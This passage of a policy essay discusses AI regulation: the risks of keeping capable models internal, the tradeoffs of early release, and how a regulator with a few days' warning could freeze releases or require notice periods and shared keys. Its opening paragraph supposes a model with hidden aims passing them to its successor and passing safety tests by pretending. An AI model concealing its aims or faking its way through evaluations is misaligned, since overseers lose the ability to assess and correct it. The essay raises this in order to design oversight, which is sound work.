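The essay argues that a rule delaying only public release does not cover the most dangerous stage, internal use, and costs outsiders the chance to study the model and react to it. A company first uses a new model internally, including for AI research, where it helps to build a more capable successor. If the first model has hidden aims, or serves only a few people, it can give its successor the same aims. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, it may be too late to intervene. A capable model might pass the safety tests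 by pretending, and competitors would be pressing the company to release. Once models can nearly automate AI research, the essay would even prefer that companies release a model publicly before using it for their own research.

Anthropic accepts part of this. A spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. But some of Mills' sources would keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently and give outsiders access only through particular products. This could reduce misuse, but it would widen the gap and give a monitor a growing number of withheld capabilities to worry about.

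The main objection to early release is misuse. According to the essay, delay probably reduces misuse at first, but its effect over one to five years is unclear, because early release also shows society what the models can do and lets more people work on defences. The essay argues that in the longer run delay will probably do more harm than good, since the worst weapons may come from technology that only much more capable AI could invent.

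Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. In cybersecurity, the same request may come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it, so refusals hurt defenders more. This suggests releasing a model early with strict biological safeguards, and giving defenders access to its cybersecurity abilities before everyone else.

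The essay argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because models of that class don't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be right, but a regulator also has to care about smaller harms. A scan with Mythos found thousands of serious issues in open-source software, and releasing the model before defenders had fixed some of them would have let attackers find the same issues. A delay of weeks or months seems justified if defenders use it to make repairs, but there is little reason for it otherwise.

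Public release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or distil it. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, though it guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A regulator trying to preserve a pause might give the drawback more weight than the benefits. It could then follow the other half of the essay's recommendation by slowing development and internal use, but slow public release as well. Some of Mills' sources go further and want companies to stop training new models. Stopping training is the only way to withhold less in future without releasing more, but it doesn't address models that already exist.

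Earlier release is the better choice when the safeguards work, outsiders have tested them, and the developer is mainly waiting for a convenient launch date. If the danger is what ordinary users could do with the capability, and nobody has built a defence, earlier release is a bad choice. A regulator that ordered release only to end its own uncertainty would cause the very release it wanted to be warned about.

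### A regulator with seven days' warning

Suppose a developer needs 21 days to release a withheld capability after deciding to, and the regulator notices 14 days after the decision. The regulator then has 7 days before the release, but needs 30 to investigate, hear the developer's case and issue an order, so it is 23 days short. The table shows what each option would have to achieve if nothing else changed.

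| Option | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the time to release | 21 days | 44 days |
| Detect earlier | 14 days after the decision | 9 days before the decision |
| Respond faster | 30 days | 7 days |
| Reduce what is withheld | The developer has the capability and outsiders don't | The capability is already public with safeguards the regulator accepts, or the developer no longer has it |

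Detecting the decision faster can't close the gap, because even a regulator that learned of it at once would have only 21 days. The regulator would have to notice the preparation at least nine days before the decision. This is worth attempting if the preparation is long and the regulator can interview staff or see the plans, but it is unreliable if the preparation looks like ordinary work.

Responding faster is probably the best place to start. The regulator doesn't have to reach its final decision in 7 days if it can freeze new access to the capability while it decides. Suppose a law allows a 30-day freeze on a named capability, and the regulator can issue it within 5 days of an alarm. A freeze issued on day 5 would last until day 35, and the full procedure would finish before then, on day 30. The US export controls on Fable 5 showed that governments can act this quickly. Unlike those controls,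 a freeze on new access would not affect existing users.

Most of these freezes could be mistakes, since only 7 of the 57 alarms in the earlier example were correct. But a company that isn't about to release the capability loses little when a regulator forbids it to do so for a month, especially if the order is confidential. The regulator can also use the freeze to carry out the 14-day interviews, which would otherwise finish too late. On the earlier figures, the interviews would clear 47 or 48 of the 50 innocent companies, and the regulator could lift the freezes on those companies early. A freeze mainly harms a company with a legitimate launch planned for that month, so that company should be able to appeal quickly.

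The freeze leaves a margin of only 2 days. If the regulator noticed after 17 days instead of 14, it would have 4 days of warning and the freeze would come a day late. So once the regulator has the power to freeze, even a small improvement in detection becomes valuable, whereas before it would have made no difference.

The regulator could also require developers to report a decision to release on the day they make it, and then wait 30 days before giving any new group access. This would give 30 days of warning from every developer that obeys, because it would lengthen the time to release to 30 days and cut the detection delay to zero. The rule should exempt the return of a suspended service to the same users. Without that exemption, it would have kept Fable 5 offline for a month after the government had approved it. A developer willing to break the rule could still release in 21 days, so the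 regulator needs the freeze as well.

Without the power to freeze, the regulator could try to reduce the work it has to do in the 30 days. If 20 of those days go to warning hospitals and water companies and helping them repair their systems, giving vetted defenders early access could move that work to before the decision. The regulator would then need only 10 days, and noticing three days sooner would close the rest of the gap.

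None of this is fast enough to stop a developer that has secretly finished everything except a week of approval, because the release would come before the regulator noticed. The regulator would have to find the preparation beforehand or ensure that the developer can't run the model for new users without a key held by someone else. Requiring such a key for every unreleased model is too expensive and intrusive, but it may be justified for the few capabilities that could do serious harm on the first day of release.

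If the intended user is the regulator's own government, a freeze or a notice rule may not help, because the officials who want the capability could overrule the regulator or exempt themselves. In that case, at least one part of the key would have to belong to a body those officials don't control, such as a court or, under an international agreement, another state.
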